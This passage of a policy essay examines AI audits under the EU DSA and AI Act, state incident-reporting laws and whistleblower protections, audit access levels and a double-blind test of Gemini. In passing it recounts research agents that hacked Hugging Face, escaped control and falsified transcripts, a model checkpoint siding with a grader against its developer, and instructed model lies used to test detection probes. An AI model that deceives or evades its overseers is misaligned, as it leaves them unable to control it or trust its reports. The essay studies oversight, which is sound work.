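The overall opinions look harsher than they are because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Counts also differ, with an earlier KPMG article reporting that 18 of 19 first-round reports (95%) were negative. The improvement on individual duties may be real, but KPMG is a DSA auditor, and auditors withheld some conclusions in both rounds.

Many of those gaps concerned the most contentious duties. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook because the Commission was already investigating the company. EY argued that the investigators might have contrary evidence it had not seen, although it also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel sees no legal basis for skipping these provisions. The DSA lets an auditor explain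 why it could not reach a conclusion, but he thinks a pending investigation is not a good enough reason.

An industry group that includes several large auditing firms had recommended this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. If he is right, the candour argument does not apply, because the auditors withheld conclusions from their published reports, and protecting their notes from disclosure would not have changed that.

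The consultancy FTI, which audited X, did not follow the recommendation and gave X negative conclusions on systemic risk even though the Commission was investigating the same subject. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO withheld its conclusions on the points under investigation, and none of its conclusions on individual duties was negative. X did nothing that the DSA forbids, since a platform may change auditors whenever it likes. Developers in Illinois will also be free to change auditors.

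Critics also object to the depth of the audits. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY often measured Facebook against Meta's own definitions of its duties. Readers can see this restriction because the contract had to be attached to the report. In its YouTube audit, EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and other large firms used similar disclaimers.

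Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They attribute this to auditors using techniques designed for financial reporting, such as checking that a documented control exists. In research they cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's documentation could miss this error. They recommend simulating users and recording what the algorithm does, which is closer to how METR and Apollo test AI models.

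The Commission is less critical. One of its officials told the news service MLex that auditors had done the first round "diligently" and that it was largely a success. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the auditor FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The Commission is now evaluating the whole DSA and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

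By then, OpenAI will be preparing its first report. According to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties. Under the delegated regulation's timetable, its first audit report would be due around the end of 2027, with publication within three months. The auditor will check how OpenAI handles risks such as illegal content and harm to users' mental health, but will not have to test whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon or attack a network.

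### The Commission's own power to examine AI models

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on providers of those with systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, conduct and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. No article requires them to hire an outside auditor. The preamble mentions independent external testing only as one way to do the evaluations, where appropriate.

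Article 92 instead lets the Commission itself evaluate models, a power it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office may do so to check compliance if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It may demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission must give the legal basis, reasons and deadline for each demand, and may fine a provider that refuses.

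This gives the Commission a much stronger position than METR had at OpenAI. But the experts work for the Commission, and Article 92 gives them no right to publish. They must also be independent of any AI provider, which could exclude auditors that developers pay. It is unclear whether free model credits, which METR accepted, would count against an auditor.

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code, as well as the effectiveness of inspections and audits. Authorities may request only data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule reassures developers but may hinder later checks, because a judge or another expert may want to see the evidence after the Commission has finished with it.

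Article 78 clearly covers experts the Commission appoints. It less clearly covers evaluators that developers hire, so those evaluators' duty of secrecy would come mainly from their contracts.

### The Code of Practice and its promise not to retaliate

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

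Under that chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company does not have to do this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

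The company must give the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The company must also keep a detailed description of its model evaluations and their results for at least ten years after releasing the model. The Code does not require the evaluators to keep their own notes.

The Code separately deals with testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over the testing or the publication of findings, provided that the evaluators:

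1. do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability
2. do not deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
3. do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety
4. do not use their findings to threaten anyone
5. follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must not allow the company to delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

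This is an unusually concrete safe harbour, and it gives evaluators part of what they asked for in their open letter of September 2026. A company would break the promise by suing an evaluator over published findings or closing the evaluator's account. But it could still decline to invite the evaluator back, which is the pressure METR described. The promise appears only in the provisions on testing after release and protects only evaluators the company has given access to, so a researcher who tests a model uninvited cannot rely on it.

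The Code would have done little to help the Hugging Face investigation. The AI Act's duties generally apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Binding and voluntary duties

| Rule | Who must follow it | Binding? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 37 and 42 | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
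| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Yes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Yes, once the Commission demands access | The same |
| AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, other authorities and people who help apply the Act | Yes | Article 78 sets none |
| Code of Practice on external evaluators | Companies that signed the safety chapter | No | None for breaking the Code itself |

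Companies can choose not to sign the Code, but they must still meet the duties behind it. Meta, which has not signed, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55. A signatory that broke its promise to evaluators would weaken its claim to be following the Code, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. An evaluator who is sued would find it harder to rely on the promise, because it is not a statutory defence. Copying the promise into the access agreement is safer, because the evaluator can then enforce it as a contract.

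### Why a company's own lawyers cannot keep an audit private

In 2003 Commission officials investigating a suspected cartel searched the offices of Akzo Nobel Chemicals and its subsidiary Akcros near Manchester. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and a lawyer in Akzo's legal department, who belonged to the Dutch bar. The companies claimed that the emails were privileged.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected the claim in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010). It confirmed an earlier ruling that a communication is protected only if it serves the client's rights of defence and comes from an independent lawyer, meaning one the client does not employ. The court reasoned that in-house lawyers depend on their employer economically and share its commercial concerns, so they cannot be as independent as outside lawyers, whatever their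 professional obligations. The earlier ruling also limited the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, which excludes most American lawyers.

US law extends privilege to in-house lawyers, so a developer that ran an audit through its legal department in San Francisco might protect some of the messages from a US plaintiff, but probably not from the Commission. *Akzo* concerned competition law, but its reasoning would probably also apply when the Commission enforces the DSA or the AI Act. National regulators follow their own countries' privilege rules, some of which give in-house lawyers more protection than EU law does.

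Hiring an outside European lawyer would help only in narrow circumstances. In 2007, at an earlier stage of the *Akzo* litigation, the EU's General Court accepted that privilege can cover a document a company prepares exclusively to seek an outside lawyer's advice for its defence. But it held that a document is not privileged just because it belongs to a compliance programme that an outside lawyer coordinates. A routine safety audit looks much more like a compliance programme than preparation for a defence. A DSA audit could not qualify for privilege at all, since the platform must send the complete report to the Commission.

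Private lawsuits have generally been less likely to expose audit records in the EU than in the US, because courts in most member states do not order broad discovery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is starting to change that. For software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a judge to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an auditor's private report in the developer's files. The judge must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

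## How much access does an audit need, and can secrets be protected?

The EU's AI Act and the Illinois audit law give examiners very different levels of access to a model itself. Experiments published in November 2026 offer some evidence on how much access an auditor needs. A test that Google allowed in August 2026 suggests developers can sometimes grant access without revealing their secrets.

### Models, records and people

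An auditor with "black-box" access can send a model prompts and read its replies, much as a customer can. "White-box" access lets the auditor see everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the values each layer calculates and passes on). With "grey-box" access, which lies between the two, the auditor might see the probability the model assigned to each word, or the activations of a few layers.

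*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reports that most outside assessors get only black-box access and argues that this can hide a model's vulnerabilities. Developers have reason to be cautious because even ordinary queries can help a rival copy a model or extract some of its training data.

An auditor learns little about a company from access to its model. To assess the company, the auditor needs documents such as risk assessments and records of decisions, logs of what models did in training and use, and conversations with staff. An auditor can have extensive access of one kind and none of another. At OpenAI in August, METR read the agents' private reasoning and interviewed researchers but could not prompt the main model.

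Readers often cannot tell how much access an auditor had, or what type. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out this information.

### What each assurance level assumes

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels that tie an auditor's confidence to its access. Each level includes the access granted at the previous level and adds more.

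| Level | Time | What the auditor typically gets | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its chain of thought; some internal information; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across the company | Problems in whatever it did not sample, long-running concealment |
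| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level-one auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. A level-two auditor reruns some of the tests itself, so it can also catch a company that reported only favourable results. Only a level-four auditor could reliably find a small, hidden training run.

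Brundage and colleagues guessed, "with very high uncertainty", that a level-one audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level-two audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They expected level two to become practical by mid-2026 if developers invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. Level three might follow in early 2027.

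Real audits do not fit the levels neatly. METR's August investigation had the kind of records and interviews expected at level two, but lacked the queries that even level one assumes, and its researchers spent only six days on site. The levels are more useful as a list of what an auditor should ask for, including staff interviews at every level, than as a grade for the access it got.

### Three simulated audits

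Brundage and colleagues based their levels on judgement and on practice in other industries. Salil Goyal and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University and Daniel Ho of Stanford tried to measure the value of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They built simulated auditors and varied how far they could see into a model, how many queries they could make, and how much computing power they had.

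The simulated auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. Its number of parameters, or adjustable settings, represented computing power. At the lowest level of access, it saw only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of the three resources 64 times.

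| | Estimating unfairness | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

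In the unfairness test, each classifier sorted made-up people into two classes, and the probe estimated how far the average prediction differed between two groups. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. Seeing further into the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the difference between groups is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

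**Manipulated answers.** The imaginary developer sometimes responded to the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different query, chosen so that the answer flipped but looked equally confident. The researchers scored the probe by how well it separated manipulated answers from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An auditor that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the query and retains more information about it. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

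The four language models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In the transcripts, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

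Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.90 with no hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With one layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92, still slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

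The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral using the reply text alone. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. A law that set one level of access for every model would therefore suit some models better than others.

Goyal, Cen and Ho conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, so a developer that refuses to show a model's internals might offer more queries instead. In their results, this works for fairness audits, where the developer answers honestly, but not when the developer may be falsifying answers, because no number of queries helped an auditor that saw only the final answer. An auditor who accepts extra queries in place of deeper access is therefore relying on the developer to answer honestly.

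### What the simulations leave out

The first two tasks used tiny models that took five numbers as input and were trained on artificial data. The lie-detection task is closer to a real audit, but the researchers knew which replies were lies because they knew what instructions the models had received. Nobody has a labelled collection of the lies that a frontier model might tell without being instructed to.

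In tests, probes trained with maximum data and full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. When a model under pressure from a harmful request chose an answer it would not normally give, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind. An auditor could therefore meet a legal standard for lie detection with a tool that misses important kinds of lies.

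In the manipulation task, the developer passed on the model's internal values for the substituted query unaltered. A real developer that controlled the feed might alter those values too. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than swapping an answer, but acknowledge that the auditor would need a sophisticated probe to notice it.

The simulations' biggest omission is everything outside the model, including documents, logs and employees, so they cannot show whether an hour with an engineer would help an auditor more than access to a hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documentation and logs. They also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

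MINT Research, which follows work on AI governance, describes a July 2026 proposal by Apollo Research to let outsiders examine training runs as well as finished models. Apollo is concerned that a model might begin to scheme partway through training and then hide it, or lose the visible signs of it, before release. Apollo wants access to intermediate versions of the model, the training data, records of the model's behaviour, and evidence of how the developer responded to warning signs.

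Apollo has tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, after giving them some extra training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Both figures come from one training run, and Apollo would benefit if developers accepted its argument, because it intends to carry out such assessments. Still, an auditor who saw only the late version could not have known that the behaviour had become more common.

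### The double-blind test of Gemini

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that their secrets may leak. Auditors have a similar worry, because a developer that sees the test questions might train its next model on them, accidentally or deliberately. Normally, either the auditor takes the risk by sending its questions to the developer's servers, or the developer takes it by giving the auditor the model's weights, which almost never happens.

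In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. The auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is a non-profit that Miles Brundage runs. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model rather than Google's most capable one. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, supplied by MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

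The test relied on a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory in hardware so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that it matches what they agreed.
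3. The developer uploads its model and the auditor uploads its questions, both encrypted. Each also uploads the code it needs.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts can use only an approved list of functions that cannot send data out.
5. When both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whomever they chose in advance.

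The software came from OpenMined, a non-profit that had tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that the model (GPT-2) and the biology questions in that trial were both already public, so the trial did not protect any secrets. Other researchers have built similar prototypes. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed theirs, described in *Attestable Audits*, for a developer and auditor that do not trust each other.

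The participants' accounts agree on who saw what in AVERI's test.

| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Questions | No | Yes | No |
| The model's replies | No | Yes | No |
| Results | A confidential report | Yes | No |
| Method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google also could not see the Singapore institute's questions or the replies. AVERI's staff graded the replies themselves. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with mostly qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment, though it accepts free model credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

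In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In the more cautious technical report, Trask and colleagues, many of whom also work at Google, disclose that some of Gemini's code remained proprietary. AVERI knew and accepted that it therefore could not inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint that was meant to reassure AVERI, and outsiders could not rebuild part of the operating software to check it.

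An enclave's security normally depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under audit. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI had to trust it more than the term "double-blind" implies.

An enclave can show which software ran, but it can't show on its own that the model inside is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues propose checking this separately by comparing statistical signatures of the two models. The test also used a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing below 5% and say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Standard contract terms might therefore do more than better chips to spread the method.

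Unlike a contract, an enclave limits what each party is able to give a court. A court can order an auditor to produce confidential material, but AVERI cannot hand over weights it never held. Google has no copy of the model's replies, so someone suing it over the model's answers on self-harm could get the test record only from AVERI. Closing the enclave could destroy that evidence unless AVERI keeps the record.

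### Protecting documents and conversations

Auditors cannot interview engineers through an enclave, and few companies would sort their internal emails into a form that approved code could search. For interviews and internal records, Brundage and colleagues draw on older methods. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", where a few people study the other company's secrets, and "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions that those secrets could improperly influence. Auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, use monitored laptops, or divide the work so that nobody sees everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive even for these methods.

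These methods make the auditor's work harder. An auditor that reads a document in a locked room may be unable to check a quotation later, and a summary can omit an important sentence. Dividing the work may prevent anyone from connecting two pieces of evidence. Security rules should therefore limit where the auditor works and what it removes, but let it keep notes that support its conclusions.

Developers can also send their models to a trusted tester. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks concern image analysis, so it is much narrower than an audit of a frontier developer. The programme protects the test data well, but developers have to trust the government with their models.

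### Writing a right of access

A law that gave auditors access only to "the model" would suit a fairness test and little else. It would not let them find out whether staff followed the company's safety framework, whether managers ignored a warning, or whether a worrying behaviour had appeared earlier in training. A useful right of access would name at least:

- the models, including internal ones and versions without safety filters
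- the models' internals, where the audit must establish that answers are genuine
- training, testing and incident logs
- documents on safety decisions
- staff, including people the developer did not suggest
- enough queries and computing power to use the rest.

The last item is easy to overlook, but a right to 100,000 pages of transcripts is of little use to an auditor who has no means of reading them. METR's free credits at OpenAI in August were worth roughly what Brundage and colleagues expected an entire level-one audit to cost.

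A law could list types of access without giving every auditor all of them. The phrase "reasonably necessary" in the Illinois law could limit each auditor's access to what the audit's purpose requires, and the simulations suggest how much that varies. But if the law has only a general phrase and no list, an auditor who needs interviews has to persuade the company that they count as "materials", and the company can hire a different auditor next year.

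The law also needs to cover cases where a company refuses to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues want quick, independent mediation, and would have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds something without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. The rule would need an exception for legal advice, which a developer may have good reason to withhold, but the audit report should still note what was withheld.

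Rules on publication cannot give an auditor evidence it lacks. If OpenAI had given up every right to redact in early August, METR could have published all it knew, but most of the relevant transcripts would still have been missing from its data. A legal privilege for the auditor's notes would not have supplied them either. A regulator or judge can ask to see the unredacted version of a report, but that version would still omit anything the auditor never received.

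## When must an auditor report a danger, and what protects it?

An auditor may find evidence that a model is already dangerous, but no US law requires an AI auditor to tell the government. California, New York and Illinois require reports only from the developer, and the laws that protect people who report a danger voluntarily mostly cover the developer's own employees.

### The developer's duty

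California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require a "frontier developer" to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident, and the other two states copied the list:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
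2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
4. a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

All three states define catastrophic risk as Illinois's audit rules do, with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but their deadlines differ.

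| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred | The same as New York |
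| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The report can be very short. California's form will require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer must report but faces no penalty under these laws for not reporting.

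None of the three laws requires an auditor to report a danger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets "a member of the public" report an incident, as the other two laws do, and an auditor could do so if its contract allowed it. However, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. An auditor's findings could also reach officials through the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must send the state, normally every three months. The developers write those summaries themselves.

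The EU's AI Act also requires the company to report serious incidents, but the Trump administration's framework for testing models before release has no public standard for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also describes the attack as outside the law, citing Politico. Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, were less certain after checking that claim against the law's definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The attack killed and injured nobody, so only the category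 on deception could apply, and they examined each of its conditions.

**Deception of the developer.** They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, METR reported that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which makes this condition much easier to meet. Snow had spoken 16 days before that report.

SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. This exception is narrower than Mission Local's description of the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

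Arnold and Llerena think **materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial harm and was far from causing mass injury. One argument that the condition was met is that California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the state would also have to show that the attack revealed an increased risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

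The claim that the attack fell outside SB 53 is therefore a state official's reading, and I think a court could decide it either way. The lawsuit California's attorney general filed in November may not resolve the question, since CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition.

The definition also requires a developer to know a lot before it has to report anything. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce information about deception and risk, so a law should not require that information in advance. They would have developers report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

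### Should auditors have to tell a regulator?

Under all three state laws, the company that built the model decides whether an incident qualifies, and it has an obvious incentive to read the definition narrowly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and most of those incidents may not have been "critical" under SB 53. But if it is true, an auditor with access to the logs could have told officials much sooner how common the problem was.

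A duty to report could also protect the auditor better than a right to report. An auditor that chooses to report can be accused of betraying the developer. If a statute requires the report, the developer has less reason to blame the auditor for it, and a court would be very unlikely to enforce a confidentiality agreement against the auditor. Accredited food auditors and financial auditors already have such duties, although financial auditors must normally go to the company's board first.

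However, a duty to report might lead developers to tell auditors less. OpenAI didn't have to give METR access, and it might have refused if METR had been obliged to report anything alarming. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with companies' own risk assessments. If a reporting duty applies only when a company carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for one, the company has a reason to do a poor assessment or none at all. A duty that applied only when a company invited an auditor would give it a similar reason to restrict audits or avoid them.

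Auditors can also be wrong, especially early on. METR's first estimate of how much of the attack its transcripts covered was too low, and METR needed OpenAI's help to correct it. An auditor that feared punishment for silence might report every suspicion, and a small state office would have to work out which ones mattered. Officials could let auditors correct a first report, as all three states let developers do, but they would still need staff who understood the subject.

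The fear that a reporting duty will make developers withhold information is most convincing for voluntary audits. When the law requires an audit, as Illinois law will from 2028, a developer can't avoid the duty by not hiring an auditor. It could still choose an auditor known for discretion and limit the notes that auditor takes. Developers would also have less reason to withhold information if the duty covered only serious dangers they had not reported themselves. Under that rule, METR would have had nothing to report about the attack when it arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, because OpenAI had disclosed its role eight days earlier.

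### Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees

An auditor with no duty to report a danger has to rely on laws that protect people who report voluntarily. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also forbids contracts that prevent such a report. A covered employee is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Illinois law uses the same definition, so neither law covers an auditor or its staff.

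In 2024, California nearly extended whistleblower protections to third-party auditors. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks as employees for this purpose. That would probably have covered much of METR's work.

SB 53's protection for employees also does not cover reports to outside auditors. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. If an engineer warned METR that her managers were ignoring a danger and OpenAI dismissed her for it, she could not rely on this protection.

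New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. However, since 2022 the state's general whistleblower law has covered independent contractors who are individuals working for the business and are not employers themselves. A consultant whom a developer hired to test its models might qualify, but an organisation like METR would not.

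The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees who report certain dangers to public safety, public health or national security, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or violations of federal law. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, where the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Because the bill is designed for individuals who work for a company and can lose pay, it would suit a freelance tester better than a researcher employed by an independent auditor, and it would not protect the auditor as an organisation.

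The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is much broader. It protects anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through work, including self-employed people, volunteers, and people working for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations connected with the person who reports. It prohibits retaliation such as blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act.

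| Law | Developer's employees | Auditor's staff | Auditor as an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only those who work on critical safety risks | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No provision; general state law applies | No provision; general state law covers some individual contractors | No provision |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only those who work on critical safety risks | No | No |
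| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Individual contractors | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes, if they learned of the breach through their work | Yes, through its link to the person who reports |

The directive protects people only if they report a breach of the law, so a danger that breaks no rule is not covered. They would normally have to go to an authority before the public, but can go public immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public or if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach. An auditor working in San Francisco on a model that nobody has placed on the EU market might have no breach of EU law to report.

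### Telling the government a trade secret

A warning about a model may reveal how the developer built it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. The Act requires employers to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants.

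Immunity for revealing trade secrets when reporting a violation to the government is probably the most useful existing protection for an auditor's staff in the US, because it covers people who don't work for the developer. If a METR researcher found that a developer had broken California law by lying about its safety framework, she could describe the evidence to the Attorney General without being liable for revealing the trade secrets in it.

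But the immunity has several limits:

- The disclosure must concern a suspected violation of law. A model can be very dangerous without anyone having broken a law, and if the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53, failing to report it would not have violated that law.
- It covers officials and lawyers, not journalists, other auditors or the companies that a model might attack next.
- It protects "an individual", so it is unclear whether METR itself could rely on it if it sent the report as an organisation.
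- It applies to claims under trade-secret law. A developer could still argue that the auditor had broken its contract.
- It does not excuse unlawful access, for example if an auditor opened files it had no permission to see.

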